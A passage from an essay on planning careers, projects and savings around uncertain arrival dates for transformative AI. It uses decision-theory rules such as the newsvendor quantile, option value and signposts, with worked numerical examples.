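### When one date does no harm

Planning around a single date is harmless if the best choice is the same for every plausible date. Consider a nurse who can take a three-month course that raises her pay immediately and covers its fee within a year. The course is worth taking if transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2033, 2050 or never. She loses part of the fee only if it arrives in 2027, which has a 10% chance.

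People can test whether the arrival date matters to a decision by making the decision four times, assuming in turn an early date, a middle date, a late date and no arrival. If the answer is the same each time, reading more about timelines will not improve the decision.

Planning around a single date also does little harm if the range of likely dates is narrow compared with the length of the plan. Someone who was sure that AI would arrive in 2046, 2047 or 2048 could save for 2047 and be off by about a year over a twenty-year plan. But hardly anyone has a timeline that narrow for AI. In the example forecast, the chance of arrival reaches 10% at the end of 2027 and doesn't reach 90% until after 2050. Even Kokotajlo's range is almost as wide. For now, this condition fits scheduled events, such as a change in the pension age, much better than AI.

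Some decisions depend on when transformative AI arrives and require a single number. A saver has to decide how many years of spending to cover, and an author has to decide how long to work on a manuscript. Neither can answer with a probability distribution over arrival dates, so both need to know which point on it to use.

### Which date to use

Statisticians face the same problem when asked for a single number. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the full distribution as the forecast and the choice of a single number as a decision that depends on how much harm errors do. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best number is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, and equally in both directions, the best number is the median. The most likely value (the mode) is best only if every miss is equally bad, regardless of size. This is true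 of a bet on the exact year of arrival but of hardly any plan, because being wrong by twenty years is usually worse than being wrong by one.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a skilled forecaster can lose to an ignorant one when nobody specifies how errors will be scored. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value and compared three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. The other two ignored the data, one always answering 5 and the other always answering 0.05. The forecaster who always answered 0.05 narrowly won when scored by absolute error, and the one who always answered 5 won when scored by relative error. Once the skilled forecaster knew the scoring rule and chose her number to suit it, she beat both of them. Similarly, two people with the same beliefs about when transformative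 AI will arrive can answer "2028" and "2050" when asked what year to plan for, and both can be right about their own plans.

For many plans, the relevant costs are roughly proportional to the error but differ in the two directions. Let d be the planning date. If arrival comes after d, the plan was too short, and each year of the gap costs a. If arrival comes before d, the plan was too long, and each year of the gap costs b. Now move d one year later. With probability 1 − F(d), arrival has not happened by d, and the extra year saves a. With probability F(d), arrival has already happened, and the extra year costs b. It is worth moving the date later as long as

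a × (1 − F(d)) > b × F(d),

so the best date is the point at which

F(d) = a / (a + b).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many customers will come. Each missing copy loses a sale, and each unsold copy is worthless the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to calculate how much cash a bank should hold. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same result for people deciding how much protection to buy against an uncertain loss, and mentions electricity grid operators deciding how much reserve power to keep.

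A saver who plans for too early a date runs out of money while still needing it, and one who plans for too late a date goes without things unnecessarily. If a year without money is four times as bad as a year of unnecessary saving, then a = 4 and b = 1, and the saver should plan for the date by which arrival is 80% likely, which is the end of 2050 in the example forecast. For an author who wants to publish before arrival, if each year of finishing late is four times as bad as each year of unnecessary hurry, then a = 1 and b = 4, and the author should plan for the 20% point, the end of 2028.

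| Cost of a year too short : a year too long | a/(a + b) | Planning date on the example forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | End of 2027 |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | End of 2028 |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | Early 2031 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | End of 2033 |
| 2 : 1 | 67% | Mid-2043 |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | End of 2050 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | None; plan for no arrival |

The last row is there because the example forecast never rises above 80%. A saver for whom running out is more than four times as bad as over-saving should therefore plan for an ordinary retirement, even while believing that transformative AI will probably arrive. If running out is exactly four times as bad, planning around the end of 2050 is as good as planning around any later date in the plan.

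The same person can reasonably hurry to finish a novel by 2028 and save for 2050. Both plans can rest on one forecast, because the novel has to allow for AI arriving early and the savings have to allow for it arriving late. Using 2028 as a reason to stop saving and 2050 as a reason not to start the novel should raise suspicion. Ord warns politicians against using uncertainty to assume whichever credible date suits them, and private individuals can make the same mistake just as easily.

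Using the median for every decision is a more defensible mistake, but it can lead to large losses. The next table gives the expected loss for three planning dates, assuming that both plans would otherwise run until the end of 2060. The unit is one year of unnecessary saving for the saver and one year of unnecessary hurry for the author, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Planning date | Saver's expected cost | Author's expected cost |
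|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 45.0 | **12.0** |
| End of 2033 | 33.8 | 15.8 |
| End of 2050 | **21.0** | 54.0 |

The saver loses about 60% more by planning for the median than by planning for 2050, and the author loses about 30% more by planning for the median than by planning for 2028. People seem to favour the middle even when the losses are clear. In experiments that Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon reported in 2000, people who played the newsvendor ordered quantities too close to average demand, even though they knew the distribution of demand.

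The planning date depends more on the consequences of each kind of mistake than on the forecast. Raising the weight on the fast view from three-tenths to half moves the author's date about seven months earlier, the median about a year and a half, and the saver's date a little over three years. Treating one kind of mistake as twice as bad as the other, instead of equally bad, moves the date by more than nine years. A person would usually gain more from working out how bad each kind of mistake would be than from reading another forecast.

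With this rule, people also don't have to guess how late a late arrival might be. The 20% and 50% points are the same whether the slowest outcomes come in 2060 or 2160, but the mean changes. If the plan runs until 2060 and no arrival by then is counted as 2060, the mean of the example forecast is the end of 2039. Extending the plan by ten years moves the mean to the end of 2041.

In practice, the harm from a wrong date is rarely proportional to how many years off it is. Hurrying a book by 22 years is not 22 times as bad as hurrying it by one, since few authors would have spent the extra decades on it. If the harm from hurrying stops growing after five years, the author's best date moves from the end of 2028 to November 2027. For a saver, the harm usually grows faster than the error. A second year without money is often worse than the first, because help from friends and credit have run out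 too, and this makes a later date better.

A more serious problem is that b, the cost of saving a year too long, depends on what happens after AI arrives. If wages collapse and capital keeps its value, leftover savings are not wasted. Suppose that outcome has a one-in-four chance once AI arrives, and that each extra year of savings would then bring a gain of 2 instead of a cost of 1. The average value of b falls to 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. With b at 1, a saver for whom running out is only twice as bad as over-saving would plan for arrival in mid-2043. With b at 0.25, a/(a + b) rises to 2/2.25, or 89%, and the same saver should plan for no arrival at all.

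### Shlegeris's four years

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, is one of the few people who have written down a planning date and their reasons for it. He used his 29th birthday to decide how much urgency to feel. In *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023), he chose to act as if he had four years before advances in AI meant he should substantially change what he was doing, and three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. The four-year period was shorter than his median estimate, and the three-year period was about what he expected.

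By the a/(a + b) rule, planning around a date before the median makes sense if choosing too late a date is worse than choosing too early a one. Shlegeris's description of his work suggests this was true for him. Much of his work was research into new techniques for keeping AI systems under control, and he thought people should not count on having time to develop fundamentally new ones in the final three years. A technique finished a year late could therefore lose most of its value, while one finished a year early would still be useful.

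He also had a reason not to choose a much earlier date. He had felt exhausted and rushed for a good part of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive overall. He compared the four years to an American undergraduate degree, in which each month is about 2% of the total, enough to matter but with plenty of room to learn. He considered planning for three years, as if he were a second-year student, but decided that four was more reasonable. He planned to devote about 20% of his effort to learning things with no immediate benefit, which hardly anyone would do if they thought the deadline was certain.

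These reasons support a date somewhat before the median. They don't establish that four years is the right choice, because he gave neither his full timeline for that phase nor an estimate of how bad it would be to plan for too long or too short a period. Applying the rule in reverse shows what choosing four years implies. For someone using the example forecast at the end of 2026, four years ends in 2030, and the chance of arrival by then is 32%. Choosing that date implies that each year of planning too long is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, times as bad as each year of planning too short. Under the same rule, someone who thinks the ratio is nearer four would choose two years, and someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would choose seven.

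One commenter objected that Shlegeris had defined his phases by people's beliefs, such as whether AI companies thought they were building transformative systems, which could be wrong in either direction. Shlegeris called the point reasonable and replied that he cared about the reality but expected beliefs to track it fairly well. The objection is a good one for research that has to be ready before dangerous systems exist, but it matters less for a job hunter, because an employer who wrongly believes that AI is about to replace junior staff will still stop hiring them.

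The four years end in 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher. This match is weak evidence about the method, even though it makes the choice look shrewd. Anyone who plans for a date before their median estimate should expect arrival to come after that date more often than not, and a later arrival would not have made the plan less rational.

### Deadlines and shared dates

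A date can affect whether a person carries out a plan, as well as how well the plan fits the world. Suppose an author would produce a book worth 10 by working without a deadline but has only a 30% chance of finishing it. With a deadline, the book would be worth 8 and the chance of finishing would rise to 60%. The expected value rises from 3 to 4.8, although the deadline makes the book worse. A deadline unrelated to AI, such as a promise to an editor, would produce the same gain, so the gain justifies setting a deadline but not believing that transformative AI will arrive by then. The author can also work to the deadline without giving up anything else, such as a pension, because of it.

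*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a guide Nikola Jurkovic wrote in December 2024, is an example of planning around a date. It is based partly on workshops with around 50 participants. Jurkovic's median estimate for the arrival of AGI, defined as AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. The guide recommends making a separate plan for each year until then. It also advises readers to "speedrun everything", meaning that people who plan to do one thing so that they can do another later should consider trying the later one now.

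Skipping further preparation is good advice for someone who keeps collecting credentials before applying for the job they want, almost regardless of when transformative AI arrives, but it is bad advice for a trainee surgeon, who needs the training before operating. Jurkovic also tells readers to look after their health. Planning around a date does no harm there, because sensible habits are much the same over three years as over ten.

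The date itself changed. In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to the guide that moved the median to the end of 2029, partly because AI's effects on the real world had been smaller than expected. In November, another note brought it back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A reader planning around the median would have expected to have almost four years in February, but just over one in November.

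A contributor to *Enough about AI timelines* argues that anyone who changes strategy with every new model is following the trend line too closely and should choose a strategy that works across many possible arrival dates. This is easier for a campaigner than for a saver, but both can review the date they plan around once a year instead of after every announcement.

A shared date also helps people coordinate. Two friends who want to start a business together gain little if one leaves their job in 2028 and the other in 2031. Both would accept 2029 or 2030, and agreeing on a year matters more than which one they choose. The same goes for couples deciding when to move and for research groups whose members need one another's results.

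Larger groups run the opposite risk, that everybody is wrong together. Ord's answer is to divide the work. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the July interview, he accepts that individuals need not prepare for every date, as long as somebody in the wider community is preparing for each plausible one. He thinks the mistake is to treat the chosen date as certain while everyone else plans around the same one.

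Specialising in this way makes sense for people who share a goal. If one researcher prepares for 2028 and another for 2040, both get the result they want if either succeeds. A single person saving for old age has nobody else preparing for 2040 on their behalf. Two partners can specialise to some extent. For example, one might stay in a secure job with a good pension while the other takes a chance on something that has to succeed soon.

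### After the date passes

The main danger in planning around a date is forgetting that it was a choice. In the example forecast, the most likely years for arrival are 2027 and 2028, at 10% each. Someone who treated "most likely" as "certain" and spent all their savings by the end of 2028 would have an 80% chance of still needing them. The author who sensibly plans for the same date has the same 80% chance of seeing it pass without arrival, but will have a finished book.

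Anyone who plans around an early date therefore also needs a plan for afterward, because the date will probably pass without transformative AI. Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano that could erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now because it may not have time for anything else, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it does. A personal plan can likewise aim for something that is usable by the early date and can be extended later, such as a short version of a book that could become a longer one, or a qualification that is worth something after two years and more after four.

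The next date should come from the same rule. If 2028 ends without arrival and nothing else has changed, the remaining probabilities must be divided by 0.8. The new 20% point is the date at which the original forecast reached 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 36%, which is August 2031. An author with another project and the same costs should therefore plan for that date, almost three years away, rather than treat arrival as overdue and plan for 2029. The new median is August 2039. The saver's new 80% point is where the original forecast reaches 84%, which it never does, so the plan for 2050 becomes a plan for no arrival.

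To other people, this can look like making excuses for a failed prophecy. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, and a partner who agreed to go without holidays until 2028 will have good reason to complain in 2029. It helps to tell the partner at the start that there is a four-in-five chance the date will pass without transformative AI arriving, and to agree then on what happens next if it does.

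## When to commit and when to wait for more evidence

The author who aims for 2028 and the saver who aims for 2050 can both start now and adjust later. Someone thinking of resigning from a permanent post or selling a family business can't undo the decision, so they also have to ask whether to make it this year or next. Economists worked out the logic of such choices for companies. A firm can't turn a factory back into money, so before building one, it should ask what it might learn by waiting. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An irreversible choice gives up that value, so it has to be better than the alternative by at least that much.

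Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper published in a journal in 1983, stated this as a rule, under which committing makes sense only if the loss from delay is greater than the chance that next period's news will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) points out that the usual advice to invest whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out option value, and its simulations show that the omission can matter a good deal. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made the idea a standard tool.

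### One switch, now or in a year

Suppose an irreversible career switch is worth +10 if transformative AI arrives early and −6 if it arrives late, compared with staying put. At even odds, switching now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. Waiting a year reduces the early-arrival value to 7 and leaves the late-arrival value at −6. If the year's evidence settles the question, the person switches only when arrival will be early, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. If the evidence is useless, switching after the year is still the best option, but it is worth only 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5.

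Real evidence lies somewhere between. Let q be the chance that it points the right way, whichever way that is. A person who follows it gets

0.5 × q × 7 − 0.5 × (1 − q) × 6 = 6.5q − 3,

which reaches 2 when q is 10/13. Waiting therefore wins only if the year's evidence is right at least 77% of the time.

Bernanke's rule gives the same answers. With perfect evidence, delay loses 3 in half of cases, or 1.5 on average. It avoids a loss of 6 in the other half, or 3 on average, so waiting is better by 1.5 on average.

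A bigger prize does not necessarily make the switch more urgent. If the early payoff were 20 now and 17 after a year, switching now would be worth 7 and waiting for perfect evidence 8.5, so waiting would still be better by 1.5. Bernanke concluded that people wait because of possible bad news, and that even an investment with an enormous expected return can be worth putting off. The result is weaker when the evidence is unreliable, because a false "late" would make the person miss a larger prize. In this example, the evidence has to be right 87% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile.

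### What another year is likely to reveal

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against counting on such evidence. He thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

Evidence from the first half of 2026 mostly supports him. In July, Rob Wiblin reviewed seven pieces of evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, including soaring revenue and a mathematical breakthrough, and shortened his own timeline by about a year. But he thought the main disagreements were still open. For example, nobody knew how wide a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, and he felt no better informed about that than a year earlier. One of the best measures had also stopped working, because the strongest models had reached the top of METR's scale for software tasks and METR had not managed to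 design harder ones. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that we "are flying blind".

The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project suggest the opposite, since the forecasters changed their views a lot on less than three months of evidence. But much of that evidence came from METR's report on Anthropic, which outsiders will find hard to judge. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain Anthropic's speed-up, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

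Letting time pass is no substitute for gathering evidence. Suppose "early" means by the end of 2033, and the example forecast gives that a 50% chance, including a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without arrival, the chance of early arrival falls to 40/90, or 44%. A switch worth 7 if AI arrives early and −6 if it doesn't breaks even at 46%, so the person would narrowly decide against it despite having learned almost nothing.

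If Ord is right, waiting is worth 0.5 and switching now is worth 2. Switching now is better only because the switch already looks good at even odds. At a 30% chance of early arrival, switching now is worth −1.2. If no useful evidence is coming, the person should then turn the switch down, since waiting would only delay that decision.

So the warning is reason enough to act now when a choice is worth making on today's odds and loses value with delay, such as retraining out of a trade that is already shrinking. It has little force when delay makes almost no difference. If the early payoff fell only from 10 to 9.9, a year spent waiting for evidence that proved useless would lower the expected payoff by 0.05. The warning also doesn't apply to waiting for news unrelated to AI, such as an exam result or a partner's job offer, because that news comes on time. Sometimes waiting is itself the irreversible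 choice, as it can be for a couple with few years left to have children.

### Commitments that can be undone

The choice often has a version that gives up less. Suppose the person takes a year's leave of absence instead of resigning. The leave is worth 8 if arrival is early and −2 if it is late, when they return to the old job a little poorer. At even odds its expected value is 3, more than that of resigning. It also beats waiting unless the year's evidence would be right more than 92% of the time. If arrival is early, the person on leave starts to benefit at once. They also learn from doing the new work, which someone waiting in the old job does not.

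People often overlook this option. Some employers without a formal policy will agree to unpaid leave if the alternative is a resignation, and one student who took leave from Harvard College had not known that students could leave and expect to return. But the option depends on actually being able to return, and a verbal assurance from a manager who may be gone in a year leaves the person closer to −6 than to −2.

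Renting works the same way for someone who moves to a new city for a job. Suppose buying and reselling a home would cost 24,000 in fees and taxes, and renting costs 6,000 a year more than owning. Renting for the first year saves 18,000 if the job fails and the person leaves, and wastes 6,000 if they stay. Renting first is worth it if the chance of leaving within the year is above 25%.

Splitting a commitment into stages can make it worthwhile when committing all at once would not be. For example, a three-year course might cost 9 and return 16 if employers still want the skill at the end, with a 50% chance that they will. Paying for the whole course in advance has an expected value of 0.5 × 16 − 9 = −1. If the student can pay 3 a year and will know after the first year whether demand will last, the expected value is 0.5 × (16 − 6) − 3 = 2. The full course still costs 9, but the student can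 quit after paying only 3 if demand won't last.

The examples leave out a drawback of these arrangements. A business partner may not invest in someone who can return to a salaried job in June, and people learn some skills only once they stop thinking about leaving. If the reversible version would bring in much less than 8 when transformative AI arrives early, the person may do better to resign or to stay.

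### Signposts

A signpost is an observation that a person decides in advance to treat as a reason to act. Writing it down with its action makes it harder to explain away later. Here is an invented list for a paralegal who may retrain as an electrician:

| Signpost | When to check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The firm hires no new paralegals for two quarters in a row | Every quarter | Pay for the first module of the course |
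| The firm cuts paralegal jobs | At once | Ask for a year's leave and take the second module |
| Businesses run by AI make steady profits without human managers | Every January | Raise the chance of early arrival and redo the comparison |
| None of these by the end of 2028 | December 2028 | Stop paying for modules and keep the job |

A useful signpost is much more likely to appear if transformative AI arrives early than if it arrives late. To raise someone's probability of early arrival from 50% to 77%, an observation has to be about 3.3 times as likely in the early case. Impressive results often fall well short of that ratio. If an AI's perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had a 95% chance in the early case and an 80% chance in the late case, seeing it would raise the probability of early arrival only from 50% to 54%.

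Good signposts are hard to choose, as the ones published for 2026 show. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from the start of 2025, described a slow path and a fast path to AGI. It listed signs the public should see on the fast path, with major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Several have clearly appeared. Tens of thousands of programmers now hand whole projects to AI agents, and Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at around $600 billion.

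AI is further behind at messy work without clear right answers. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager hired two baristas and got the electricity connected, but also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a test that imitates a month of office work, the best model completed a task in full about 3% of the time. Even in the essay's slow path, AI keeps improving at mathematics and coding while struggling with work like this, so progress in mathematics is not evidence for one path over the other. Wiblin says profits at AI-run shops would change his mind far more.

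One item misled in the other direction. The essay predicted that the fast path would need a fundamentally new technique every year, preferably one that lets AI keep learning on the job. Useful agents arrived about a year before Wiblin might have guessed, with no progress that he could see on continual learning. Anyone waiting for that technique before acting would still have been waiting when the agents arrived, so it is safer to watch for results than for the method expected to produce them.

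The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) offers a cleaner test because it gave probabilities. In January it listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance, which implies about five successes out of ten. By 13 August AI had clearly managed two: beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel, and the newsletter counted a fourth, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, as beaten "in spirit". It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding.

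One author judged that AI milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme events. Tasks that are easy to specify are also unusually easy for AI, so a list of them tends to overstate progress. This is a good reason to be cautious about raising such probabilities, and it applies to nearly every public scorecard of AI progress.

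The signpost rated most important in the 2025 essay, how much AI speeds up AI research, is the one outsiders can observe least. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI set that goal itself and used its own metrics to judge whether it had succeeded. Even professional forecasters change their measures. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved away from METR's time horizon because nobody could say what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. A signpost close to a household's own plan, such as the firm's hiring, has the advantage of a stable meaning.

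### How often to revise

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

In a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions about world events, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the weaker ones made rare, large changes or repeated their first answer (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020, *Small steps to accuracy*). The researchers also gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training. Scientific American reports that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and more accurate forecasts. The training may have improved accuracy in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that the change in updating caused the improvement.

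A person's current estimate should also match what they expect it to be, on average, after the next revision. Someone who says 50% today but expects to say 60% after next month's model release already has a reason to believe 60%, and should say so now. Likewise, a reader who has seen several forecasts shift to earlier dates and feels sure the next one will too should move their own estimate earlier now.

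The direction of a revision can still be predictable. In the example forecast, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 20%. There is a 90% chance that 2027 passes without arrival, which lowers the figure to 11%, and a 10% chance that arrival happens that year, which raises it to 100%. The average is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 100%, still about 20%. A forecaster whose estimate for 2028 falls slightly every few months may therefore be updating correctly.

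Repeated swings in belief are more suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's beliefs must on average become more certain as they move. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), and prove that the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 45% and up to 65% has a total movement of 0.1425, but their uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0225. One such run could be bad luck, but a habit of them suggests overreaction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes the likely pattern, in which people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. Weekly product launches are weak signals, so reacting to each one can produce these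 swings.

Unlike revising a forecast, changing a plan usually involves some loss. In the earlier comparison of policies, switching from ignoring the forecast to hedging gained 7p − 2, where p is the chance of early arrival, so hedging was better when p was above 29%. If each change of plan reduces the payoff by 1, the person should start hedging only when p rises above 43% and stop only when it falls below 14%. Between those figures, they should keep whichever plan they have. Someone whose estimate moves between 25% and 35%, and who changes plan whenever it crosses 29%, loses 1 each time for a gain of at most 0.45. If the estimate is likely to move again soon, the range should be wider still, because the new plan may not last long enough to make up for the loss.

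The best times to review a plan are therefore when it is easy to change, such as the end of a lease, the due date of the next course fee instalment, or the last month in which an employer will take someone back from leave. For most people, that means once or twice a year. Between those dates, the paralegal doesn't need to respond to new models and forecasts, but should act in the week the firm starts cutting jobs.

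## How much to save

Most people can change their pension contributions every month, so a decision about saving is easier to reverse than resigning from a job or selling a business. The amount is harder to decide, because if transformative AI arrives soon, people may never need their savings, or they may need more because AI has taken away the wages they were counting on.

### Why savings may never matter

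Economists have long had a model of saving for a future that may not come. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) assumes that people weight the satisfaction from spending at each future date by their chance of being alive then. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) explains that this adds the death rate to the discount rate, the rate at which people already value later satisfaction less than satisfaction now.

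The hazard rate for AI raises the discount rate in the same way, but only for arrivals that make savings useless. In the example forecast, the hazard rate for 2027 is 10%. If half of all arrivals would make savings useless, the saver's discount rate rises by about 5 percentage points. Log utility is a common assumption under which every doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. Under it, someone whose discount rate was 1% and whose savings earn 3% would have planned for spending to grow by about 2% a year. They should now plan for it to fall by about 3% a year, which means spending more today and saving less.

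A model with only two periods shows how much less. A person earns 100 now and nothing later, savings earn no interest, and q is the chance that the savings will matter. With log utility, the person chooses savings s to maximise

ln(100 − s) + q × ln(s).

At the best amount, one more unit saved adds as much expected satisfaction later as it takes away now, so 1/(100 − s) = q/s, and

s = 100q / (1 + q).

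Without AI, q is 1 and the person saves 50. If q is 0.2, the example forecast's survival probability for the end of 2050, the person saves 17.

People who are more afraid of poverty should cut their saving less. Log utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra unit of spending is inversely proportional to the square of spending, so someone living on half as much values it four times as highly. At this risk aversion, the best amount to save at q = 0.2 is 31.

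| Chance that savings will matter | Saving with log utility | Saving with risk aversion of 2 | Saving in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 44 | 47 | 40 |
| 50% | 33 | 41 | 25 |
| 20% | 17 | 31 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 18 | 2.5 |

The last column follows a rule from *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025). A saver estimates the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement and saves that percentage of the normal amount. At 20%, the rule gives 10.

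In this model, the rule reduces saving too much. A low q makes a retirement that depends on savings less likely, but that retirement would cost just as much. If it happens, the person has to live on whatever they saved, and the less they saved, the more each extra unit would help. With 10 saved, saving one more unit would add 0.2/10, or 0.020, to expected satisfaction later and subtract only 1/90, or 0.011, from satisfaction now. At q = 0.2, the rule is right only for someone with a risk aversion of about 0.73, who minds poverty less than log utility implies. Denkenberger's first calculations also favored saving somewhat more than the rule suggests, but a simple rule is easier to follow, and young savers can adjust as they learn more.

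The rule also assumes that savings become useless whenever transformative AI arrives. If they instead have a 25% chance of staying useful after it arrives, q rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The best amount to save is then 29 with log utility and 39 with a risk aversion of 2.

A state pension can reverse the comparison. If a person will receive a pension of 20 in any future where savings matter, normal saving is 40, so at q = 0.2 the rule gives 8. A log saver should then save nothing, because the pension already provides as much as such an unlikely future justifies, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 should save 17. Existing savings of 20 in a pension fund have the same effect. This is one reason why a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same timeline can sensibly disagree about whether to keep contributing.

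State pensions are uncertain too. Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) cites an official projection that the main US Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, which would cut benefits by 22% unless Congress acts. If the pension of 20 were cut by that much, the log saver's best amount would rise from zero to about 4.

Savers also know that their timelines will change. Huang and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary death by comparing two retirees with the same survival curve today. The first retiree's death rate follows a known path, while the second's changes unpredictably with their health. With log utility, both initially spend the same amount. With a risk aversion above 1, the second initially spends more, though the difference was fairly small in the paper's numerical experiments. If AI risk works the same way, a person who expects to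 revise their timeline should save roughly what today's timeline implies.

### Why AI can be a reason to save more

The two-period person had no later income to lose, but most workers do. Suppose someone earns 100 now and expects to earn 50 later. Without AI, they should save 25 and spend 75 in each period. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that AI ends the later wage while savings keep their value. With log utility, the person maximises

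ln(100 − s) + 0.5 × ln(50 + s) + 0.5 × ln(s),

and the best amount is 42. Most of the increase makes up for a lower average wage, since someone certain to earn 25 later would save 37.5. The rest is insurance against having to live on savings alone. Even a 10% chance of losing the wage raises saving from 25 to 31.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of a one in three chance that wages will fall below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Savings are most valuable if wages collapse and no public income replaces them, so the 20-year probability that matters to a saver is lower than one in three. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building significant savings as a buffer against a wage collapse.

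Few people have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. Someone who saves a quarter of their pay and spends the rest puts away one year of spending every three years, before any returns. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, the example forecast's median, that adds up to a little over two years of spending. This would cover a long gap between jobs, or the wait for a government to start paying people whose work AI has taken, but not decades without wages unless investments grew enormously after transformative AI arrived.

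### When the two reasons balance

The later period can now turn out in three ways. With probability a, the person earns the wage of 50 as usual. With probability b, the wage disappears and savings keep their value. With probability d, savings make no difference, because everyone is dead or rich or because the savings themselves are gone. The best amount with log utility satisfies

1/(100 − s) = a/(50 + s) + b/s.

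AI should leave saving unchanged if the equation holds at s = 25. The person then spends 75 now, and later spends 75 with the wage or 25 without it. An extra unit is worth three times as much to someone living on 25 as to someone living on 75, so the equation becomes 1 = a + 3b. Because the three probabilities also add up to 1, this gives d = 2b. A log saver should therefore save less than before if "savings make no difference" is more than twice as likely as "wages disappear", and more if it is less than twice as likely.

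With a risk aversion of 2, the extra unit is worth nine times as much to the person living on 25, and the ratio rises from two to eight. The next table uses the example forecast's 20% chance that transformative AI will not arrive by the end of 2050 and divides the other 80% in three ways.

| Wage continues | Wage disappears, savings keep their value | Savings make no difference | Saving with log utility | Saving with risk aversion of 2 |
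|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 5% | 75% | 7 | 21 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 21 | 32 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 32 | 40 |

The chance of an ordinary future does not affect whether b or d is larger. If one person expects transformative AI in 2030 and another expects it in 2050, but they agree about what it will bring, they should therefore adjust their saving in the same direction, and the first person should adjust more. The third row shows that two people who share every belief about AI can still adjust in opposite directions because one is more afraid of ending up poor.

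These results assume that savings keep their value without growing. If each unit saved grew to four when wages disappeared, a log saver would still save the same amount, because the higher return exactly offsets the lower need for each unit. For someone with a risk aversion of 2, the ratio at which saving stays the same would fall from 8 to 1.25. A person who expects very high returns after arrival may therefore need less savings than the table suggests.

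### A race to be rich at arrival

In these examples, a saver cares only about how much they will have. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a future in which it also matters how much everyone else has. When transformative AI arrives in this model, it replaces all human labour at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income that used to go to workers now goes to whoever controls the AI. Wealth at that moment decides who that is. Household i receives

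lᵢ = (kᵢ/K)^λ / [average of (k/K)^λ across all households],

where lᵢ is its amount of AI labour relative to the average household's, kᵢ is its wealth at arrival and K is average wealth. The number λ measures how strongly wealth counts. Take two households with wealth of 100 and 300. If λ is 0, each gets half the AI labour between them. If λ is 1, they get 25% and 75%, in proportion to wealth, and if λ is 2, they get 10% and 90%.

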